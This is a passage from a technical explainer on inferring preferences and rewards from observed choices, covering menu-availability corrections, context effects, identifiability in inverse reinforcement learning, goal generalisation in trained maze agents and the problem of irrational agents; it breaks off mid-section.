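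If the extra option has the feature, the error goes the other way. The average rises to 8/9 and the observer infers a weight of 2.08. When $j$ options have the feature, $k$ options lack it, and the person takes it in a share $p$ of choices, the correct weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{j}{k}$$

The formula gives 1.39 in all these cases. But it treats every option as a separate alternative, and a person might treat two nearly identical options as one.

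Young children seem to make this kind of correction. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five red discs out of a box of toys. Red discs made up all of the toys in the box for some children, half for others and 18 percent for the rest. The child then saw a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and had to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

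| Share of the box made up of the chosen toy | Times children picked that toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1.67 |

Squirrel's profile was the same in all three conditions because every toy he took was a red disc. Five random draws would all be red about one time in 32 from the box that was half red, and about one time in 5,000 from the box that was 18 percent red. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that a logit model combined with Bayes' rule closely matched the children's answers.

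The main mismatch between the model and the children's choices was in the first condition. The model treats a choice from a box of identical toys as uninformative, but children picked the disc more often than the 0.67 expected from guessing. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing. Adding an unseen alternative to the model improved its fit. If this explanation is right, the preference for the disc should disappear when children know that Squirrel has to take something.

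### What the rejected options add

Adults use the rejected options in more detail. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave each of 85 students 47 cards, each showing one person's choice among one to five options. The options were bags of candy for 43 students and sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X, or could tolerate shock X.

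The person on every card chose an option that contained X, so the profile for X is 1 on all 47 cards, and the average of what people chose gives observers no reason to rank one card above another. But the students who ranked candies largely agreed on the order, with an average correlation of 0.90 between one student's ranking and the group's. The card they ranked as the strongest evidence showed someone turning down four other candies to get a single X. A card where someone chose X and three other candies over one different candy ranked much lower, since most people would choose four candies over one.

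Jern and colleagues explained the rankings by inverting a model of the decision. Each candy has a weight $u$, a bag's reward is the sum of the weights of its candies, and the person chooses by the logit rule. After seeing a choice $c$ from a menu $M$, the observer updates a prior belief about the weights with Bayes' rule:

$$p(u \mid c, M) = \frac{p(c \mid u, M)\,p(u)}{p(c \mid M)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the choice, averaged over all the tastes the person might have. When almost anyone would make the same choice, the denominator is close to 1 and the observer learns little. In one example, each candy has a weight of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected weight starts at 1.40.

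| Bag chosen | Bags rejected | Expected weight on X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

The first choice gives no evidence about X because both bags contained it. The last two choices show that turning down more bags strengthens the evidence.

For the experiment, Jern and colleagues used a continuous range of weights, without fitting anything to the students' answers. They compared two ways of using the full model to order the cards with two versions of the model that each used only part of Bayes' rule. They scored each by its rank correlation with the students' average rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

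| How the model orders the cards | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weight on X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X has the highest weight | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the choice, assuming X has the highest weight | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How surprising the choice is | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The third model fails because it doesn't account for other explanations of a choice. A person with only one bag to choose from is certain to take it, so the model counts this forced choice as excellent evidence of a preference. The model based on surprise makes the opposite mistake, counting a choice as evidence because it was unlikely. When all four bags on a card contain X, each bag is an unlikely choice in advance, but choosing any of them couldn't show whether the person likes X.

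The main alternative was a model that used surface features of the choice without modeling the decision. Jern and colleagues listed ten features, such as the number of candies taken, the number turned down and whether X was in every bag, and fitted a weight to each by linear regression. In one test, they fitted the regression to 37 cards, used five more to select its features and had it predict the order of the last five. Over 500 random splits, its correlation with the students' judgments averaged 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. The inverse model's correlations on the same cards were 0.98 and 0.90.

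The result is much less clear for shocks than for candies. A version of the regression that favoured fewer and smaller weights scored 0.88 on the shock cards, almost as high as the inverse model. When the regression was fitted to all the shock cards, it beat the inverse model on the average rankings with only two features, whereas for candies it could not do so even with all ten. A single feature also fitted 21 of the 39 students in the shock analysis better than the inverse model did, though the best feature differed from student to student.

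*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) appears to report the same experiment, since the numbers of students and exclusions are identical. In the shock condition, eight students ranked the cards much as the model based on expected weight did, and twelve followed the model based on the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. Nine others fell into two groups that surface features fitted better, and ten fitted no group. The two inverse models disagree about someone who accepts four shocks, including X, instead of one, because this choice suggests a high tolerance for all four but doesn't show that X is easier to bear than the other three.

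The observer needs to know how features are grouped into options, as well as which ones the person chose and turned down. Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, tested this with pairs of choices. One person took a bag with only candy X and turned down a single bag containing A, B and C. Another also took a bag with only X, but turned down three bags with one of those candies each. Their lists of chosen and rejected features are identical, but participants thought that the first person liked X more, because that person could have had three candies and settled for one.

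In another pair, one person took X alone and turned down two bags of one candy each, while the other took X with a second candy and turned down two bags of two. The second person gave up more to get X, which suggests a stronger preference for it, but might have wanted the other candy. Participants leaned towards thinking the first person liked X more, as the model predicts. The psychologist Darren Newtson had found the same result in 1974 but could not explain it.

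The people on the cards were invented, so nobody could check whether the students' inferences were correct. The experiments show that ordinary observers take account of the options on offer, and that a logit model with Bayes' rule describes well how they do so, at least when the options are things people want.

### Counting features along a route

When one choice leads to another, the rejected options include everywhere else the agent could have gone. Suppose an animal crosses nine patches of red ground to reach the only tree. A simple count gives nine for red ground and one for trees, although the animal wanted only the tree.

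*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) examines how people handle this problem. In the relevant experiment, 150 people collected coins on a grid of hexagonal cells while a computer-controlled predator moved around it. The predator was after either trees, red ground or the robot that the participant controlled. Participants played on several maps and, after each game, rated how much the predator liked or disliked each feature.

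Wise and colleagues compared five ways of inferring the predator's preferences:

- count the features of the cells it entered
- count the features straight ahead in the direction it was moving
- make the same count, then subtract the features it would have met in the other five directions
- find weights whose policy gives the same average features, as in maximum-entropy methods
- try out different weights, work out how a predator with those weights would move on the map, and use Bayes' rule to compare them with its actual moves

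The third method corrects for availability only along straight lines, so it can't account for a predator that goes around a wall. The last method, which uses the whole map, fit the participants' ratings best. Its adjusted $R^2$, a measure of the variation a model explains after a penalty for complexity, was 0.09. The next best model scored −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time.

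A score of 0.09 is still low, so the winning model leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The experiment also put feature matching at a disadvantage. The version Wise and colleagues used assumes features stay in place, but for a third of the participants the predator chased the moving robot. Most cells had no features, which left little to count. So the study gives good reason to doubt simple counting, but it isn't a fair test of feature matching in general.

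Nearly all participants (99.3 percent) rated the predator's preferences more accurately than we would expect if they had learned nothing. They also used what they had inferred to predict the predator's next move. In the model that best fit their predictions, the predator's goal had an average weight of 0.87 and its recent habits only 0.13.

### Known tastes and hidden options

An observer who already knows what an agent likes can instead use its choices to infer what was on offer. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, used this version of the problem to separate inference from imitation. In a brain scanner, 43 participants learned the food preferences of two agents, one with tastes like their own and one with opposite tastes. Once they knew an agent's preferences, they watched it choose between slot machines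 that paid out food.

Three machines gave the same three foods, but each with different probabilities. The agents found out which food they had won, but the participants never saw it. On a third of the trials, the participants had to choose a machine for themselves, knowing they might have to eat the food it gave.

Copying an agent works well if it shares your tastes, but if its tastes are the opposite of yours, you end up with the food you like least. Participants chose their own best machine about equally often after watching either agent, although they made worse choices overall after watching the agent with opposite tastes.

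A more sophisticated imitator could copy the first agent and reverse the second one's choices, so Collette and colleagues gave their imitation model a measure of how similar the agent's tastes were to the participant's. The inverse model, which estimates each machine's chances of dispensing each food, still explained nearly all the participants better. The clearest difference was in how often participants chose the middle machine after watching the agent with opposite tastes.

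The scans also showed that activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area that earlier studies link to reasoning about other people's minds, followed the value of a choice to the agent and not to the observer, even when their tastes were opposite. The participants were keeping track of the agent's values, but they had learned those values before the slot machine task began. The experiment therefore shows that people can do more than copy choices, but it doesn't show that they can infer both an agent's tastes and its hidden options from the same record.

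### When the menu changes the choice itself

The corrections so far assume that a menu limits what the agent can take but doesn't change how it judges each option. In the logit model, the odds between two options stay the same when we add a third, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. When we added a second option without the feature, the probabilities became 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the odds between the original two stayed at four to one. A new option can therefore only lower the shares of the existing ones.

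Real choices sometimes break this rule. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give a hypothetical example in which 70 percent of people choose a trip to Paris and 30 percent a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee, which nobody has a good reason to choose, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40 percent. Researchers call such changes context effects, and this kind a preference reversal. They have observed context effects in individuals as well as in group averages, and also in jays and honeybees.

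De Peuter and colleagues use a model by Howes and others in which people have stable preferences but can't see exactly how good each option is. The chooser has a rough impression of each trip's value and makes rough comparisons of individual features. London with coffee clearly beats the plain London trip, which is a small piece of evidence that it is a good trip. There is no similar evidence for Paris. A chooser who combines all this evidence sensibly can therefore shift towards London without any change in what they want. Some researchers concluded instead that people have no stable preferences for an observer to find.

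A simpler approach lets the weights depend on the menu. In the linear context logit model of Tomlinson and Benson, the probability of choosing option $x_i$ is proportional to

$$e^{(w + A\bar{x})\cdot x_i}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the features on the menu, and $A$ is a table of numbers specifying how this average changes each weight. The options on offer now affect the profile in two ways, by limiting what the agent can take and by changing the weight on each feature.

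Suppose that after we add the third option, our person chooses an option with the feature 75 percent of the time instead of the predicted 67. Correcting for the number of options gives a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, compared with 1.39 on the old menu. The context model fits both results if the weight is 2.60 minus 2.43 times the share of options that have the feature. In this model, the feature matters more to this person when it is rarer. But two menus are just enough to determine the model's two numbers, so we would need a third menu to test it.

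De Peuter and colleagues tested such models on four sets of human choices. The table shows how badly each model predicted choices not used to train it, measured by total negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Choices | Ordinary logit | Context logit | Noisy comparisons | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
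| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model improves on ordinary logit by 1.7 to 6.5 percent. The gain is modest, especially since the researchers who collected the hotel and property data designed the menus to produce context effects.

The models differ much more in the preferences they infer. In the voting district study, people picked the more compact of two districts, and small groups also ranked larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues used the weights inferred from the pairs to predict those rankings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, agreement was 0.162 for ordinary logit, 0.286 for the context logit and 0.622 for the model with noisy comparisons. So two models can predict choices almost equally well but infer different preferences. However, the models with context effects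 needed extra constraints on their parameters to infer weights that agreed with the rankings, and compactness is a judgement about shapes rather than a matter of taste.

Another context effect draws people towards the middle of whatever is on offer, which is especially troublesome for anyone who reads an average as a target. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. They made the posters by hand to control the differences between them, and ranged them from sparse to busy on a scale from −3 to +3. High-variance sets covered the whole scale, while low-variance sets stayed between −1 and +1. People chose a central design on 56 percent of high-variance trials and 34 percent of low-variance trials. When they had to pick the poster that best represented the set, the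 figures were 66 and 38 percent.

Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety pushes people towards the middle, but their design makes the comparison hard to interpret. Each high-variance set had two posters at the centre of the scale. Each low-variance set had four, but the measure counted only two of them, and the observed central share was 34 percent. If people divided their choices evenly among the four, the true central share would be 68 percent, higher than in the varied sets. If the measure actually counted all four, chance would be 50 percent, and the observed share would be below it.

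The 56 percent figure is more solid, since two posters out of eight would get 25 percent of the choices by chance. Chen and Jiao attribute it to ensemble perception, the ability to take in the average of a group of objects at a glance. They acknowledge that people may instead be avoiding extremes or looking for a compromise. Another possible explanation is that people like moderately busy posters, as the ideal-point model would suggest.

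The correction for availability can't distinguish people who like moderately busy posters from people who always look for a compromise. A compromiser's choices centre on the middle of the menu and vary less than the options do, so the formula for $t$ gives the middle of the menu as the target. We could tell the two groups apart by showing the same people posters whose busyness ranges from 0 to +6. Those who like moderately busy posters would still choose designs near 0, while those who look for a compromise would move to about +3.

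## What the average leaves undetermined in a new environment

A record of the menus lets an observer correct a profile for availability, but only for the environment where the agent made its choices. Even if the observer has measured every relevant feature, and the agent either always takes the best action or follows the logit rule with a known amount of noise, an endless record fits more than one reward. The differences between those rewards can start to matter when the environment changes. The problem is even harder if the agent makes unknown kinds of mistakes.

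### Two explanations of a bus ride

A traveller stands at a station. The red bus goes to the beach, where the traveller swims before going home. The blue bus goes straight home. There are three states (station, beach and home), and the only choice is which bus to take.

The observer counts rides on each bus and swims. The traveller takes the red bus every day, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the feature expectation is 1 red ride, 0 blue rides and 0.9 swims. Here are two rewards that fit:

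| Traveller | Red ride | Blue ride | Swim | Total by red bus | Total by blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach lover | 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Red bus lover | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The totals are the same, so an observer can't distinguish the two travellers by their choices at the station. Watching for longer doesn't help, since a logit traveller takes the red bus 99.3 percent of the time under either reward.

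Now the bus company changes one route, so the red bus also goes straight home. The beach lover switches to the blue bus, because a red ride is now worth 0 to them. The red bus lover still takes the red bus. In the old environment, red rides and swims always came together, so the data determined only their combined value.

### Changes to the reward that don't show

The second reward in the table is a shaped version of the first. Potential-based shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

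$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential is 10 at the beach and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for the ride to the beach and subtracts 10 from the reward for the swim. Discounted back to the station, the loss of 10 is worth 9, so the two changes cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment with that discount factor.

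This is consistent with the bus example, where the shaped reward went wrong after the route changed. The table in that example gives the 9 for boarding the red bus, while the formula gives it for arriving at the beach. On the old route, boarding the red bus always meant arriving at the beach. On the new route, the formula gives nothing for taking the red bus, so the blue bus is again the better choice. The observer can't know which version is right, because nobody had taken the red bus straight home before the route changed.

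Shaping is one of several changes that can go unnoticed:

| Change to the reward | Does it show if the agent always takes a best action? | Does it show if the agent follows the logit rule with known noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Set every reward to zero | No | Yes, unless the agent chooses at random |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | No | Yes |
| Add the same amount to every step of an endless task | No | No |
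| Potential-based shaping | No | No |
| Make an inferior action even worse | No | Yes |
| Change the reward in places the agent can't reach | No | No |

The third row holds only if the task never ends. If we subtract 10 from every step of the beach lover's trip, the red route totals −10 and the blue route −6, so the traveller takes the blue bus to get home in fewer steps.

As with the earlier logit weights, how often the agent makes mistakes shows how much better one option is. If it took the blue bus on about 7 rides in 1,000, that would show that the red bus is better by 5.

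How much is still open? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for logit agents. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the observed policy, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of each next state and $\lambda$ the amount of noise. Then for any numbers $v(s)$ at all, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

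produces exactly the observed policy. The probability of an action depends on what it pays now plus what it leads to later, and the policy doesn't show how to divide the total. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. Perfect knowledge of the policy fixes 300 of them and leaves 100 free, one for each cell.

This freedom is harmless if we only want good behaviour in the same environment, but it can be a serious problem in a new one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that whatever numbers we choose for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions exactly those numbers in the new environment. For example, the old record is compatible with a reward of −100 or +100 for taking the red bus straight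 home. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on the next state, so a narrower class of rewards can leave less undetermined.

### A room the agent never enters

Suppose a cleaner never goes into the study. The profile records no time there whether the cleaner dislikes the room, the door is locked, or the owner has forbidden entry.

The fitted weights depend heavily on whether the observer assumes the study was open or locked. If it was open, a logit fit gives the study a strongly negative weight, as it does for any option the agent always turns down. If it was locked, the cleaner had no choice to make, so the record contains no information about the study.

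Skalse and colleagues prove that if a perfect agent could reach a state but never visits it, the reward there can be almost anything, provided that going there is worth no more than what the agent does instead. So even if the study door is open and the cleaner never goes in, the room could contain something the cleaner would love, as long as getting to it is unpleasant enough.

We can model the owner's ban as a missing option or as a large penalty for entering the study, and both models fit the same record of choices. To tell them apart, we have to change the situation. If somebody leaves £10 on the desk, a cleaner who mildly dislikes the study may go in, but a cleaner who is locked out can't. A cleaner who obeys the ban however much money is on the desk also stays out, so to distinguish this cleaner from one who is locked out, we would have to lift the ban or unlock the door.

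In another house, a program that matches the cleaner's average will also avoid the study, even if that study is open and dirty.

### The average, the policy or the reward

An observer who moves to a new environment can take along the average itself, the policy or the inferred reward. Different changes break each of them:

| What changes | Average | Policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | May be impossible to match, or not worth matching | Has no rule for new options | Ranks new options, if their features have the right weights |
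| Dynamics (what actions lead to) | May now require worse behaviour | Repeats actions that now lead elsewhere | Works if the data separated immediate rewards from later ones |
| Other agents | Still reflects the old opponents | Responds to opponents who have gone | Works if the data showed how payoffs depend on the others |

After the route change, nobody can match the old average of 0.9 swims. Taking the red bus comes closest to the old profile because it still matches the number of rides on each bus. A feature-matching program and a copied policy therefore both take the red bus, and both mispredict what the beach lover would do. The correct reward would give the right prediction, but the observer cannot identify that reward from the old record.

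Cao and colleagues connect this problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy, so a model fitted to the old decisions will mispredict the new ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. To predict its effect, we have to know what investors want from trading as well as how they trade now.

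### Watching the agent in a second environment

The bus company's new route can also solve the observer's problem. Let $r$, $b$ and $m$ be the rewards for a red ride, a blue ride and a swim. On the old route, a logit traveller took the red bus 99.3 percent of the time, and on the new one the same traveller takes it 1.8 percent of the time. The log odds give

$$r + 0.9m - b = 5, \qquad r - b = -4$$

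Subtracting gives $0.9m = 9$, so a swim is worth 10 and the traveller is the beach lover. We still can't tell whether the rides are worth 0 and 4 or 10 and 14, but both predict the same choice of bus because every trip includes exactly one ride.

A second discount factor also distinguishes a beach lover from a red bus lover. A less patient beach lover, with a discount factor of 0.5, values the red route at 5 and takes it 73 percent of the time. An equally impatient red bus lover still takes it 99.3 percent of the time, because the reward is immediate.

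Cao and colleagues prove the general result that an observer can determine the reward shared by two logit agents, up to an added constant, if the agents' discount factors differ or their environments are different enough. The observer has to know both environments, both discount factors and the amount of noise. Amin and Singh had earlier shown that an observer who can choose suitable environments can recover a reward up to a constant and a scale.

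Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two environments are different enough. Each state and action gives one equation like those above, and the unknowns are the values of all $n$ states in both environments, $2n$ in total. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the equations satisfied, so at most $2n - 1$ of them can be independent. The reward is identifiable, up to an added constant, exactly when $2n - 1$ of the equations are independent.

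In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states each, the count was always 35, the maximum. Rolland and colleagues also tried a grid of 100 cells where moves went astray at random. Watching two experts there was enough to recover the reward, whether they differed in noise setting (0.4 and 0.2) or in discount factor.

With real data, small errors in the estimated dynamics can make a redundant equation look independent in the test. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with the size of those errors.

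Some rewards can't be learned from an agent's choices, however many environments we watch. The traveller may love sunshine, but the weather is the same whichever bus they take, so no choice can reveal that preference. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the environment. Their examples include weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations. Not knowing the reward is harmless until the agent gets some control over the variable, for instance by moving to a sunnier town.

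### Narrowing the possible rewards

If a second environment isn't available, the observer can assume more about the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) was an early attempt to learn rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change. It splits the learned reward into a part that depends only on the state and a part that has the form of a shaping term, and keeps only the first for use in new environments.

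A reward of this kind can assign value to the beach but not to the ride on the red bus. It would predict the beach lover's switch to the blue bus only because it excludes the other explanation from the start, and it would give the wrong prediction for the red bus lover. Cao and colleagues later worked out exactly when one logit agent is enough to identify a reward that doesn't depend on the action. Rolland and colleagues noticed that this condition is the same as the one for two discount factors in a single environment.

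A short list of features can narrow the possibilities in the same way. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest. Each of its 400 states combined the firm's capital with a productivity level outside its control. Two versions of this environment gave 552 independent equations, but identifying an unrestricted reward requires 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: sales, remaining capital and investment. With that assumption, the equations determined the weights exactly, at 1, 1 and −1, and left no unknown constant, because no combination of these features gives the same number in every situation. But they had built the reward from these features, and an observer of a real firm would have to guess them.

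### Transfer without a unique reward

An observer may not need the exact reward to predict behaviour in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the old environments works in the new one if and only if watching an expert there would rule out none of those rewards.

Researchers tested this on a 400-state grid, where the state was the agent's position and the wind direction. The wind pushed the agent one step, and the agent couldn't affect the wind, so the reward was never identifiable. But after watching four experts, each with different odds for the wind directions, the researchers could train an optimal agent for any other odds. Watching more experts didn't improve the result. The researchers suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

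The bus example fails this test, because we would learn something new by watching the traveller on the new route, but not by watching another hundred days on the old one.

Expert demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it helps to choose informative environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then picks whichever dynamics should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They report a guarantee that covers transfer to any dynamics, with a rate that doesn't depend on how many are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

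### New opponents

The environment can also change because other people in it do. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer each player's reward separately while holding the others' behaviour fixed, which avoids solving the whole game. The observed behaviour remains an equilibrium under the learned rewards, meaning no player would gain by changing strategy alone, but those rewards can describe a very different game from the original.

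They show this with Chicken, in which two drivers head for the same junction. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who goes straight gains a little. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. In the demonstrations, the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. The method learned these rewards:

| Driver | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.255 | −0.245 |
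| Second | −0.233 | 0.267 |

The first driver now likes to swerve and the second likes to go straight, with no conflict between them. These rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly but leave out the danger of a crash. If two drivers with the second driver's reward met, both would go straight, and each would count the crash as a gain of 0.267.

Fu and colleagues measured the loss from this kind of error in simulated auctions with four bidders, where the winner pays the highest bid. They learned from auctions in which the first bidder valued the item at 1 on average and the others at 1.33, 1.66 and 2. They then lowered each rival's average value by 1 and measured the first bidder's payoff again.

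| First bidder's strategy | Old rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Known auction rules, learned valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network's reward did better than the copied policy against the old rivals and worse against the new ones, although the second difference is well within the variation between runs. Its share of the best payoff fell from 87 to 79 percent. Fu and colleagues report that the copied policy also did worse against the new rivals, but its share rose from 81 to 83 percent, so the table is weak evidence against copying.

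The evidence for the last row is much stronger. With the auction's rules built in, the program only had to learn how much the bidder valued the item, and it achieved about 98 percent of the best payoff against both sets of rivals. The test was favourable because the rules it assumed were the true ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that an observer who can't narrow the reward in this way could watch the same agent play against various opponents, but they didn't test this.

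### Trained agents outside their training mazes

So far the observer has had to infer an unknown reward from behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) chose the reward themselves, trained agents on it and then measured what those agents pursued in new situations.

Each agent was a neural network that learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. When the cross is the only object in the maze, going for red things and going for crosses earn the same reward. To separate colour from shape, Brown and Young put two objects in each test maze. They used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs.

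Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo method from chess, which assumes a form of the logit rule. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90 percent of the remaining pairs (leaving out near ties), which object an agent would reach more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had never covered. Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all the objects with a given feature. Since every colour appeared equally often with every shape, differences in availability didn't distort these averages.

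Shape generally mattered more to the agents than colour, and crosses mattered most. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. Brown and Young fitted a model of how training on one object affects the value of others, and we can use its published numbers to compare two training goals. The calculation assumes the agent starts with no preferences and trains until its values settle. The percentages are shares of the value the agent puts on its own training goal.

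| Training goal | Same shape in blue | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

In the model, an agent trained on a red cross mostly values crosses, while one trained on a red diamond values redness slightly more than diamonds. The reward had the same form in both cases and left open which feature the agent would value more. That depended on which feature was easier for the network to learn, and an observer who saw only the training mazes could not tell which it was.

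Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still favoured blue things in the tests. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for it and produced much less interest in the new feature. Agents trained on such a pair in opposite orders could therefore end up with different preferences.

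The fitted model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It picked the right object in 88 percent of the clearer cases, and 79 percent when Brown and Young left out the probability of reaching neither. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, with one run for each training history, so the ranking of features may not hold for other designs.

The experiment also tested the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. On the study's measure, prediction error was 0.368 for random guessing, 0.125 for the best possible sum of feature values for each agent, and 0.092 when each object had its own value. Summing feature values therefore captured most of what could be predicted about these agents, but some of their preferences were for particular combinations of colour and shape.

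## Agents that make mistakes and features that are missing

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that an agent's choices are good apart from random error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also describes them as assuming that the agent's policy is optimal for how the environment really works. But people are impatient, misjudge what their actions will lead to, and act on features that the observer's model leaves out. An observer who ignores this can mistake an error for a preference.

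### Good choices plus noise

The usual version of the assumption is the Boltzmann model, which gives each action a probability of

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent chooses at random when the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, and comes closer to always taking the best action as $\beta$ grows. For single choices with $\beta = 1$, this model is the logit rule.

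If one of two options is better by one point, the agent takes it 62 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 73 percent with $\beta = 1$ and 88 percent with $\beta = 2$. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every preference weight, so the learner can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the weights from the agent's choices. A wrong $\beta$ is therefore harmless for most purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a wrong $\beta$ leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged, and Villin and colleagues use the same fact to handle experts who are noisier than the learner assumes.

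A wrong $\beta$ matters if the agent is more reliable in some situations than in others. Suppose a driver gives wide roads a weight of 1 everywhere, but her $\beta$ is 2 in her home town and 0.5 in an unfamiliar city. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a weight of 2 at home and 0.5 away, and concludes that she cares less about wide roads when she travels. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, suggests letting $\beta$ depend on the state and estimating it from several people who share a goal. With only one person, the method can't separate low reliability from weak preference. Lerner did not manage to run the planned experiments, so the idea is still untested.

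### Impatience that looks like a taste

Random errors average out over a long record, but systematic ones don't. Suppose an office worker can eat a sandwich now, valued at 6, or wait five steps for a hot lunch, valued at 10. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 would value the delayed lunch at 7.74 and, with $\beta = 1$, choose it 85 percent of the time. This worker has a discount factor of 0.8, so values the delayed lunch at 3.28 and chooses it only 6 percent of the time.

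The observer knows that the sandwich is worth 6 but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.95. If $L$ is the value of the lunch, the log odds give

$$0.95^5 L - 6 = -2.72, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = 4.2$$

The observer concludes that the worker likes sandwiches better than hot lunches. A helper that could bring either one immediately would therefore bring a sandwich, although the worker would rather have the hot lunch.

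Changing the wait helps the observer, but watching the same choice for another year doesn't. If the lunch took one step, the worker would choose it 88 percent of the time, while the observer's model predicts 12 percent. With data from both waits, the observer can solve for the two unknowns and get the right values, 0.8 and 10.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational agent in random decision problems and a driving task. Treating them all as Boltzmann agents made the inferred rewards far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, an agent that looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

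When the observer knew how an agent was irrational, it sometimes inferred the agent's aims more accurately than it could from a perfect agent. A perfect agent's choices show only which option is best. The way an imperfect agent's choices change with the delay or the stakes can also show how much better that option is.

However, even with a correct estimate of the office worker's discount factor, we can't tell whether the impatience is a mistake. The worker may undervalue anything delayed and regret the sandwich every afternoon, or may be hungry and really mind waiting that much, and the choices would be the same in both cases.

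### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly needs to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

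Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Here are four explanations of a worker who always takes the sandwich:

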